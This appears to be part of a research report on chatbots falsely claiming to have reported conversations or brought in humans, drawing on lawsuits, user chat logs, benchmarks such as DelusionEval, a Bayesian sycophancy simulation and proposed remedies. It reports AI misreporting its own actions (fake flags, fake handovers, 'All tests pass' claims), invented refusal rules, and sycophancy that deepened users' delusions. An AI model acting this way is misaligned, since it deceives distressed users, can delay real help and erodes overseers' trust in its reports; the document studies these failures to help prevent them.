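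Weird Darkness' *The AI That Convinced a Man He Could Bend Time* quotes more of the self-report from the lawsuit. In the self-report, ChatGPT took the blame for encouraging "dangerous immersion" and promised not to do so again. It had no way to keep that promise, because a conversation does not retrain the model while it is going on. The next user would have talked to the same ChatGPT, unchanged by what it had promised Irwin's mother.

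## How often does it happen, and do newer models still do it?

No published study appears to count false claims of escalation separately. The closest measure covers a broader category, ability misrepresentation. On that measure, most newer models do better than GPT-4o, the model Brooks and Shamblin used, but a few do not. How often ordinary users receive false claims of escalation is unknown.

### The logs of 19 users

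The best evidence from real conversations is the set of chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 users. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about 81 percent of them with GPT-4o. Some users answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. One user supplied nearly a third of the messages.

The researchers read samples of the logs, listed recurring behaviours, and reduced 53 categories to 28 "codes", each with a written definition. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context. For ability misrepresentation, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

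The code applies when a chatbot "claims or implies that it has capabilities or limits that it actually lacks". It excludes claims about things the chatbot can do, such as searching the internet, and claims too vague to have a concrete meaning. The codebook lists one chatbot's statement that it had received a user's "entire core download" as an example of what not to count.

The annotator found that chatbots misrepresented their abilities in 83,342 messages. Such messages made up an average of 36.7 percent of the chatbot messages each user received, and every user received at least five.

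Conversations also tended to go on for longer after a message of this kind. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

At the same point in a conversation, e^β₁ is the remaining length after a message with the code divided by the remaining length after one without it. This ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest. Ability misrepresentation was among the seven codes most strongly linked to longer conversations.

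This is only a correlation. The equation doesn't control for the individual user, so a few people who enjoyed both role-play and very long chats could produce the link even if no message kept them talking.

### How far to trust the 36.7 percent

To check the annotator, three researchers judged 20 messages for each code, ten that the annotator had marked and ten drawn at random, and the majority view counted as correct. For ability misrepresentation, the annotator marked 14 of the 20 messages, but the majority agreed with only 5 of those. It missed none, so all its errors made the behaviour look more common.

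If people upheld the same share of all the marked messages, the true figure would be about 13 percent. But 14 messages are too few for a firm correction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share upheld runs from about 16 to 61 percent, which would put the true figure between about 6 and 22 percent.

The human judges were not very reliable either. All three agreed on only 12 of the 20 messages. In one disputed message, a chatbot told a user that it could feel their feet on the earth. Two judges did not count this as misrepresentation, but the researchers later thought it probably was. Some of the annotator's nine apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

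The paper also gives two different values for agreement between the annotator and people on this code, 0.25 in its tables and 0.08 in its discussion of limitations. Both are poor on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics, or for finding messages that people then check.

Even with better annotation, the code would still cover more than false claims of escalation. The codebook's positive example is a chatbot describing physical sex with the user. The chatbot expressed romantic interest at least five times in 14 of the 19 logs, so a large part of the 83,342 messages may be descriptions of physical affection rather than claims of escalation, but nobody has published a breakdown.

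### The same conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, shows how newer models respond to some of the same users. Moore and colleagues cut these users' conversations into windows of up to 20 messages. At each user message in a window, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply, which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores. The researchers then discard that reply and continue with the original chatbot's reply in its place, so any correction the model made to a false claim is lost before the next test.

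For ability misrepresentation the researchers used 39 windows from 14 users.

| Model | Replies that misrepresented the model's abilities |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.6% |
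| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 1.4% |

A newer or larger model is not reliably better. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, misrepresented its abilities less often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 did so far less often than any of the three. Google's larger model improved between versions 2.5 and 3.1, while its small Flash-Lite model got worse. The three Claude models have similar rates, and the smallest, Haiku, has the lowest. The companies' models also came out at different times, so the table is a poor ranking of companies.

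The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. For the four delusional codes combined, the drop also remained when the researchers left out any single user. The benefit of high reasoning is much less certain. The percentages all fit a total of 350 replies per model, so 5.1 and 1.4 percent would be 18 and 5 replies, and each model answered each prompt only once. The researchers found no statistically clear effect of high reasoning on GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour overall.

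It is also unclear what GPT-5.4 stopped doing, because *DelusionEval* takes its definition of ability misrepresentation from the earlier study. The paper's published example comes from Grok, which told a user reading a novel that it was sitting with them in the lamplight, and added that this was "in my mind". A model could score much better just by no longer describing such scenes, while still falsely telling a user like Allan Brooks that it had reported the conversation.

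### Why these are not everyday rates

The researchers took the 10 percent of windows in which the annotator had marked the most messages, then kept those where a human reviewer agreed that the behaviour was clearly present. GPT-5.4's rate of 5.1 percent therefore comes from some of the worst conversations available, and its rate in an ordinary chat, such as one about recipes, must be far lower.

The original chatbot's messages probably raised the rates further. GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations in which GPT-4o had already made extravagant claims, and it might never have reached that point on its own.

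The test's rates could also be too low because the models had no memory of earlier chats and none of the instructions that ChatGPT receives from OpenAI. Moore and colleagues suggest that such differences may partly explain the gap between GPT-4o's new replies and the original transcripts.

A model can behave very differently in a chatbot product than when researchers access it directly. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Research assistants held half of them on the ChatGPT website, copying messages across by hand. The other half ran through the programming interface (API), which most researchers use and which *DelusionEval* also used. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside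 help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse on the website. When the researchers tested the same model through the same interface two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. This test used more realistic conditions and supports the improvement found in *DelusionEval*, but Kirgis and colleagues did not score claims about the chatbot's own powers or actions.

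The effect of long conversations is also uncertain. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 behaved worse in longer conversations, but that finding combines four delusional codes, and the researchers did not test the effect of length on any other model. Nicholls and colleagues saw the opposite in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which grew more cautious over 116 turns with a fictional user, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. GPT-4o, by contrast, began by denying that it was conscious and ended by calling itself "an emergent mind". Claude asked the frightened user, "Will you step away from the mirror and call someone?" and did not claim to have called anyone itself.

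A test with one invented user isn't enough to settle the matter, and the two studies tested different versions of GPT-5. Together they suggest that long conversations make some models less reliable, but that this isn't inevitable.

### The models of autumn 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and the evidence about them is indirect. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to Shamblin's situation. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

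All 17 chatbots suggested such help at first, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. On average, the chatbots acknowledged their own limitations in 35.5 percent of replies after a refusal. In four of the five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version acknowledged its limitations less often.

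That trend is discouraging, but a chatbot that doesn't mention its limits has not made a false claim. Nepal and colleagues don't report how often chatbots said they were bringing in a human, though they could probably work it out from the 41,450 replies they collected. They describe giving the chatbots no tools, so any statement that a counsellor was on the way would have been false.

Developers' safety documents report on related kinds of honesty. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. In its document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Neither finding includes a rate for invented actions.

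Tests of coding work come closer because the model has to describe what it did. *Section 4a*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's document for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists dramatic reductions in "misleading claims about own actions". According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *DelusionEval*, Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented its abilities in 21.1 percent of replies. The two tests define and provoke dishonesty differently, so a good score on one is little evidence of how a model would do on the other. Fable 5's 4.6 percent is encouraging for programmers, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to make a false report to a distressed user.

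### Comparing claims with logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) checks coding agents' claims against logs of their actions. One agent said "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another said it had sent its changes to a shared server, but its log ended with a command that lists changes without sending them.

Similar claims occur in customer service. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated customer wanted to return boots bought nine months earlier without a receipt. The model, Muse Glimmer 30B, wrote in seven replies in a row that it was looking something up or checking it, but never called a tool. It made no tool call in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, while Qwen 3.8 27B made at least one in every conversation. The software around Muse Glimmer may have discarded some tool calls before they were logged, so the model may have called tools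 more often than the log shows.

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) tested banking chatbots by telling them only that certain information was "loading", then having a simulated customer press them for a commitment. The chatbots invented technical faults, and one promised, "I'm monitoring it and will update you as soon as it clears." ChatGPT told Brooks something very similar, but the banking conversation involved no delusion or distress.

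How often a model fabricates can depend heavily on its instructions. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1 percent of responses, the model invented a value or refused by citing a made-up rule or limit. The rate rose to 24.67 percent under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. It fell to 0.87 percent when an added sentence required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before answering. The rate of false escalation claims would depend just as much on instructions, so any study measuring it would have to publish the ones it used.

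*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints about agents. In 679 of them (10.3 percent), the agent had misdescribed its own actions. Another 204 were about the agent's tools, including one in which the agent falsely said it could send an email. These figures don't measure how often agents make false claims, because they cover only complaints, and users don't complain about false claims they still believe.

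A study of chatbots could use the same method. Researchers would collect every message in which a chatbot claims to have reported something, handed over a conversation or contacted an outsider, then look for the record that should exist if the claim were true.

| Claim in the chat | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| "I have flagged this conversation" | A successful call to a reporting tool |
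| "Your words set off an automatic flag" | An entry in the safety classifier's log |
| "Staff will review this" | A place in the review queue |
| "A human is taking over" | A message in the chat from a member of staff |
| "I have emailed the agency" | A successful tool call and a copy in the sent folder |

Reading the chat alone is not enough to tell whether a chatbot really escalated a conversation, but some automated graders do only that. The grader in *SCOPE* (2026) counts a customer-service reply as an escalation if, among other things, it "informs the user that a human agent will contact them". It would very likely have counted ChatGPT's promise to Shamblin as an escalation.

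The study would need two rates. The first is the share of all conversations in which a chatbot falsely claims to have made a report, which would show how many people are affected. That share may be tiny, so researchers might have to search a very large number of chats. If it were one in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims. The second is how often a chatbot falsely claims to have made a report when a user asks for one, which matters most to a user in Brooks's position.

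Outsiders could estimate the second rate with a simple test. They could give current models Brooks's demand for a report, both at the start of a conversation and after a long one, with no reporting tool available, and count how many claim to have complied. Repeating the test with a working tool, and with one that returns an error, would show whether the models' claims match what happened.

Real chats are harder to check, but some of the necessary records may already exist. Ten of the 19 users gave Moore and colleagues their logs in a file format that can include ChatGPT's tool calls. The researchers left out most of this hidden material because they were studying what users saw. Those files could at least show whether ChatGPT called any tool before claiming to have done something.

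Only the developer can also check its classifiers and review queues. OpenAI says it now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, so it already has much of what it would need for such a count. But ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks involved no tool call, so monitoring only tool use could miss similar ones.

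## Did the claims deepen delusions or delay help?

False reports, false handovers and outward referrals could strengthen a user's false belief by making it seem that somebody outside the chat takes it seriously. They could also stop people from looking for help by making it seem that help is already coming. Each harm needs its own evidence. Allan Brooks was deluded when ChatGPT urged him to warn the authorities, but not when it claimed to have reported their conversation. Zane Shamblin was suicidal, and the published excerpts of his chats don't suggest that he was deluded.

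### Why a made-up flag looks like evidence

A user with a strange new belief often has only the chatbot's word for it. When the chatbot claims that the developer's safety system has marked the conversation "high-severity", something else appears to have examined the supposed discovery and found it alarming. Advice to warn a security agency can have a similar effect, because people assume that an adviser wouldn't suggest it without good reason.

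Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect could be:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they have discovered a real danger, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a high-severity flag is 20 times more likely if the danger is real. After one flag, the odds rise to 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. If the user treats a second flag as independent of the first, the odds rise to 400 to 99, or about 80 percent. A third flag, treated the same way, would raise the probability to almost 99 percent.

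The user's arithmetic is correct, but the flags don't exist. If the chatbot is just as likely to claim a flag when there is no danger as when there is, the true ratio is 1, not 20, so the belief should stay at 1 percent however many flags the chatbot claims.

Even a little suspicion would protect the user. Suppose they allow a 10 percent chance that this chatbot always makes its flags up. If it doesn't, they expect a flag 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 4 percent of the time when it isn't, still a ratio of 20. One claimed flag then raises their belief in the danger to only about 6 percent. A second leaves it at about 6 percent, because a chatbot that invented one flag would invent the next as well.

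These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured what users conclude from a claimed flag.

### Delusional spirals in an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether somebody who always applied Bayes' rule correctly would be safe from a flattering chatbot. They simulated conversations about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts undecided, at 50 percent, and each round has four steps:

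1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to how strongly they believe each answer.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the right answer.
3. The chatbot tells the user about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot says whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not it is true.
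4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They happened significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A user who gets only sycophantic replies receives no real evidence and becomes certain of whichever answer they favoured at the start. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so the flattery added to the harm done by the fabrication.

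In this simulation, a single reply multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so an undecided user needs 12 more replies for the wrong answer than against it to become 99 percent sure. The imaginary flag multiplied the odds by 20, which is more than seven such replies would combined. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate flags, but the comparison suggests that one believable claim of outside attention could sway a user more than several compliments.

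The user in the basic version is "ideal" only in how it reasons. As in the example of the flags, the reasoning is flawless but starts from a false premise, in this case that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. When a larger share was sycophantic, the user usually noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot.

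Restricting the chatbot to true statements also reduced spirals without ending them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. But a truthful chatbot could not falsely claim to have escalated a conversation, so the restriction would work better against those claims than against flattery in general.

The model leaves out a lot, including lost sleep, the wish to be a genius and the chance to ask a brother for his opinion. Starting at 50 percent also makes spirals more likely than starting at 1 percent would. The simulation shows that sycophancy is enough, in principle, to produce a delusional spiral even in someone who reasons well. It can't show that this happened to Brooks, or how much any one claim contributed.

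### What the order of events rules out

A claim can't have caused something that happened before it, so the dates narrow down which harm each claim could have done.

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT claimed or urged | What the user believed at the time | Harm it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mid-May | Brooks should warn security agencies | His theory was real | Deeper delusion |
| 17 May | An agency was probably watching Brooks | His theory was real | Deeper delusion |
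| 24 May or soon after | It had reported the conversation with Brooks | His theory was false, and ChatGPT had misled him | Delay |
| 4 July | A human was taking over Shamblin's chat | Unknown, but he asked within moments and got a correction | Brief delay |
| 25 July | A human was taking over Shamblin's chat | Unknown | Delay in the last minutes |

ChatGPT's false claims to Brooks that it had escalated their conversation therefore can't have caused or prolonged his delusion. Even if he had believed them, a flag for "false technical validation" would only have confirmed the fact that ChatGPT had misled him.

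The warnings ChatGPT urged Brooks to send are different, because they came while he still believed in the theory. They didn't create the belief, since he was already convinced enough to write to officials. But when the officials didn't reply, ChatGPT explained their silence as surveillance. If he hadn't sent the emails, he might not have begun looking out for agents. This is the best evidence in his case that urging him to contact officials made his delusion worse.

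It is plausible that the warnings deepened Brooks's delusion, but his case alone can't show it, because people can come to feel watched without writing to anybody. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, three users felt watched, and none of them was one of the two who wanted to tell the authorities about a discovery. Brooks was also barely eating or sleeping by then, which could have made him fearful anyway.

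Gemini's alleged check of a number plate is more like the imaginary flag than anything ChatGPT told Brooks, because it came while Jonathan Gavalas was still deeply afraid. The only evidence for this is his family's complaint, so it too is only plausible.

### Do a chatbot's words affect the user at all?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that these people would have become deluded anyway. Patients once built delusions around radio and television, which supplied the content without necessarily causing the illness. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this argument on about 390,000 messages in logs from 19 users.

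Researchers compared two statistical models. In the first, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot could make later delusional messages from both more likely. The second was identical, except that the chatbot's messages had no effect on the user. The first model fitted the chat logs much better.

With so many messages, even a weak influence would pass such a test, so its size matters more. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion by about 50%. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded sooner. The largest average effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. This suggests that once ChatGPT has endorsed a delusion, it may keep doing so without much further prompting.

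Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next. They acknowledge that this is necessary for causal influence but doesn't prove it. A sleepless night could make a user write stranger messages for hours and draw strange replies from the chatbot, which would look like the chatbot influencing the user. The researchers also counted delusional statements of every kind, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots claiming to flag conversations or urging users to warn others.

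Users' accounts suggest why such claims might be persuasive. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. They described strong validation from chatbots, which sometimes took on the role of an "intellectual authority". Some of the nine had contacted outsiders, publicised their work or pursued patents. A user who regards the chatbot as an expert will hear its advice to warn an agency as expert advice. But the interviewees were recalling a painful time after they had learned to see it as a spiral, and they may remember the chatbot as more persuasive than it seemed at the time.

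### Waiting for someone who isn't coming

A chatbot's false claim that it has reported a conversation or handed it over could delay help, because a person may stop looking for help they think they already have. Someone who believes that a counsellor is joining the chat has less reason to ring a hotline, and someone who believes that the safety team has their complaint has less reason to write to it. This does harm only if the person believes the claim and would otherwise have sought help that could have arrived in time.

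Brooks probably does not meet the first of these conditions. He asked for proof, and he wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, repeatedly and in detail, according to Nolan. He might have written sooner if ChatGPT had admitted that it couldn't file a report, but he would have reached the same support staff.

Brooks may have needed medical help more than a review of the software. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had suicidal thoughts around the time he confronted ChatGPT. ChatGPT's false claim to have reported the conversation was a poor response to that, since even a real report would have led only to a software review. Brooks is now in therapy, but it is unknown whether the false reports delayed it.

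Shamblin's conversation ended no more than about a quarter of an hour after the chatbot first promised him a human, which left very little time for help. Kuznia and colleagues report that on his last night he wrote that it was nearly 4 am, that the first promise came almost ten minutes later, and that he sent his final message at 4:11. One of the family's lawyers told CNN that it was unclear whether he rang the hotline that night, but that the timing made it "HIGHLY unlikely".

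A few minutes can matter a great deal in a suicidal crisis. ChatGPT promised him contact with a human one reply before it gave him the hotline number. Nobody knows if he believed the promise, so nobody knows whether it stopped him from seeking help. After the correction on 4 July, he may have ignored the promise or hoped that this time it was true. If he believed it, it might even have delayed a suicide attempt by giving him a reason to wait.

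The false handovers also accounted for little of any delay in getting help. Shamblin had told ChatGPT in January 2024 that he was putting off finding a therapist, although his father had offered to help, according to The Lanier Law Firm. ChatGPT encouraged him to go, so its later promises don't explain his reluctance. By July 2025 he was, by his own account, using AI apps from 11 am to 3 am every day, and had dealt with AI more than with people for a month. On his last night, ChatGPT talked with him for hours about ending his life before it gave him a number to call. Those hours are stronger evidence that it delayed help than its promise, near the end, to hand him over to a human.

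A chatbot can also delay help without claiming to have done anything. Jane Doe's lawyers allege that when her former boyfriend's loved ones asked him to see a mental health professional, he asked ChatGPT what it thought, and it assured him he was sane. Some people turn to a chatbot to understand what a chatbot has done to them. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster on the interviews by Yang and colleagues, quotes a participant who said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral."

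An honest reply would not have guaranteed help either. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4 percent of them. Many users went through repeated crises, and the researchers suspect that giving out phone numbers isn't enough for everyone.

### When contacting outsiders helped

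Referring users to other people sometimes worked against the delusion. Brooks began to have doubts when nobody responded to his warnings, according to NPR, and those doubts led him to put his question to Gemini. The cryptographer's puzzles could also have exposed the theory as false, as Joe Alary's programmers did with his.

NPR also describes James, a man in upstate New York who kept his delusion to himself. He believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He didn't want the company to find out, and his friends didn't know how deeply he was involved. He was still convinced when he began reading a New York Times article about Brooks in the summer of 2025. A few paragraphs in, he realised the same thing had happened to him. He sent the article to his friends, who replied with sympathy.

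Brooks wrote to dozens of strangers, and his delusion ended in about three weeks. James told nobody and was still trying to rescue his chatbot more than two months after Brooks's delusion had ended. These two cases are weak evidence against the idea that contacting outsiders only makes things worse.

ChatGPT's advice to contact outsiders deserves only part of the credit for the good that followed. The agencies' silence helped Brooks only after he rejected ChatGPT's explanation for it. He spoke to the Times after he had recovered, so James recovered because of Brooks and the newspaper, not a referral from ChatGPT. Eugene Torres is a better example of the advice helping, because ChatGPT did send him to a reporter, and her article warned the public. But a less careful reporter might have published his story about the 12 other victims as fact.

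People who recover are also easier to find than those who don't. Brooks and James now help run the Human Line's support group, which has about 200 members. Someone who still takes an agency's silence as proof that they were right has little reason to join.

### People who were already unwell

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports people had sent to the Human Line about harm to themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. About a third of all reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 5.9 percent mentioned a psychotic disorder. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9 percent of all reports and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4 percent.

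These figures make it unlikely that every case is an existing psychosis that took on a new subject, but they are uncertain because the reports were often short, nobody checked the diagnoses, and the raters agreed poorly on which illnesses were new. The researchers say that their data can't show causation. They recorded whether chatbots validated or challenged beliefs and whether the chatbots encouraged harm, but not whether the chatbots claimed to have reported anything.

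Several of these studies also drew on the same support group, the Human Line. It supplied many of the logs that Moore, Mehta and their colleagues used, and its chief executive co-wrote the study of 185 reports. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than if each had found its own participants.

Moore and colleagues cite evidence from outside the group. A review of psychiatrists' case notes from a large psychiatric service found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. These patients were already in psychiatric care, so the review is better evidence that chatbots can worsen an illness than that they can start one.

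Shamblin had been unwell too. The family's lawyers say he had considered suicide once in high school and that a doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. They blame ChatGPT for his decline, which they date to the months when it began talking to him like a friend. His illness and ChatGPT may both have played a part, because a bad reply may hurt someone who is already depressed more than someone who is well.

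The death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, shows how hard it is to separate the harm of deepened delusions from the harm of delayed help. Nolan reports that Taylor came to believe he had found a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. His illness came before ChatGPT, but this belief could hardly have formed without it. The chatbot at first appeared to encourage his anger, and later urged him to get help. That same day his father called the police, hoping for a psychiatric assessment. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Human help did reach him, so delay alone can't explain the harm in his case.

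Giving deluded people false claims of escalation in an experiment would be unethical, but researchers could test on healthy volunteers whether such claims replace real reports. The volunteers would use a chatbot with a harmless fault, such as an out-of-date bus timetable, and would have a form for reporting problems to its developer. When a volunteer asked the chatbot to report the fault, it would either falsely claim to have done so or admit that it couldn't. If volunteers who received the false claim filled in the form less often, the difference would measure this substitution, at least for a minor complaint. OpenAI could look for the same effect in its own records by checking how often users write to support after ChatGPT says it has already passed their complaint on.

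## What have developers, courts and lawmakers done about it?

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot what it can't do. A developer can add a few sentences to the system prompt saying that the product has no tool for reporting a conversation, that staff can't join the chat, and that a user who wants either should write to the support desk. The model can then repeat these facts instead of making something up. When Sethi and Kenzhebayev made models state whether a tool had worked before answering, invented results became rare. An instruction about reporting might also work, though no published study appears to have tested one.

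The instruction also has to stay accurate. If a ChatGPT user has nominated a trusted contact, that person may really be alerted, so saying that ChatGPT never contacts anyone would also mislead the user. OpenAI has to update the instruction whenever the product changes, and businesses that build chatbots on its models have to write their own.

Steven Adler made this one of his main recommendations after reading Brooks's transcript. Futurism quotes him calling Brooks's attempt to file a report "one of the most painful parts for me to read". Adler also wanted companies to use the safety classifiers they had already built, encourage users to start new chats more often, and give support staff the training and time to deal with people in Brooks's position.

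### Grading and checking what the model claims

Developers can also train the model to describe its actions honestly, provided graders see the record of tool calls next to each reply. The closest known example is OpenAI's training of GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't finish a task.

A model trained this way could learn to avoid certain phrases but still deceive users. If graders penalise "I have escalated this", the model might switch to "your concerns are being heard", which a distressed user would understand in much the same way. The tests would have to include vague reassurances as well as explicit claims.

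Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had missed ChatGPT's flattery because it "hadn't run the right tests". OpenAI has since built a broader set of tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), that measures how well models follow the company's written rules, including those on honesty. A model could score well overall and still falsely claim to have escalated a conversation, so the tests would help most if they included a user who demands a report that the model can't make.

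Training makes a false claim less likely. A check on each reply could stop one that the model had already written:

1. The model drafts a reply.
2. A second program looks for any claim to have reported something, alerted someone or brought in a human.
3. If it finds one, it searches the conversation's log for a successful tool call that would make the claim true.
4. If there is no such call, it sends the draft back for correction before the user sees it.

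The third step is easy, because the log either contains the call or doesn't. The second is harder, because "I've flagged three problems" can be a true statement about an essay, and a character in a user's thriller may say that the police are on their way. A promise such as "this will be reviewed" has no matching tool call, so the checker would need to know what the company's other systems do.

Researchers tried a similar arrangement for a different purpose in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025). A second model reads each new message along with everything before it and checks whether the user and chatbot are forming a parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided emotional attachment. A check on claims to have filed a report should be easier to build, because such claims are true or false while attachment is a matter of degree. It would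 still add some cost and delay to every reply.

A program that checked only the model's drafts might not have helped Zane Shamblin. His family's lawyers suggest that OpenAI's safety software inserted the promise that a human was taking over. If so, the program would have missed it, and someone would have had to check whether the stock message was true.

### What a real reporting tool would cost

A company could instead make the claim true by building a reporting tool. Its design depends heavily on who is allowed to start a report.

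Suppose the model decides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to Santa Clara University, so that is about 560,000 people. Imagine a model that reports 90 percent of them and wrongly reports only 1 percent of everybody else:

- correct reports: 0.9 × 560,000 = 504,000 a week
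- false alarms: 0.01 × 799,440,000 ≈ 8 million a week

Only about 6 percent of the reports would be about someone with those signs, and no company could hire enough people to review them all. The error rates are invented, but screening a very large population for any rare condition gives a similar result unless the detector is extremely accurate.

Staff could handle the volume of reports if only users could start them. If one in 100,000 weekly users did so, staff would receive 8,000 reports a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,330 hours, or 33 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes may be too short for the worst cases. Reading Brooks's whole transcript at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours, so a reviewer would need a summary. A summary by the same model would repeat that model's errors.

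A report also shows private messages to strangers. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect no consequences. If users learn that a chatbot can report them on its own initiative, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot won't be able to point them towards help. Others may keep talking but word their messages to avoid being flagged. Users are much less likely to hold back if reports are sent only at their request, especially if they can see what will be sent and cancel it.

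A button outside the conversation would be even better for someone like Brooks. The model would have no part in the process, so it could not misdescribe it. OpenAI could also email the user a receipt with a reference number, which the chatbot could not fake the way it can invent a number in the chat.

Each of these designs needs a person to receive the report. Training would help support staff recognise a complaint like Brooks's, but a warning like Jane Doe's also needs someone who has the authority to suspend an account, or who can at least pass the case to a colleague with that authority.

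Of these remedies, developers are known to use written honesty rules, training against bluffing and tests of compliance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to check every consumer chat for false claims of escalation, or to have given its ordinary chatbot a tool for sending a conversation to staff. Adler has warned about relying on what companies choose to disclose. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, he wrote that they tend to publish material suggesting that they are "on top of mental health impacts". But a company that had fixed the false claims would have good reason to announce it, so the lack of announcements is some evidence that none has.

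### The companies' written rules

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told them not to mislead users and to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". A false claim of escalation breaks this rule because it misstates both a capability and an action. OpenAI also told its models to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction, which covers Brooks's demand almost exactly. It forbade comforting untruths too, including white lies told to reduce a user's anxiety.

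Under the same document, the model should not let its own earlier messages change how it interprets these principles. ChatGPT's promise to escalate Brooks's conversation should therefore not have influenced its answer when he asked for proof.

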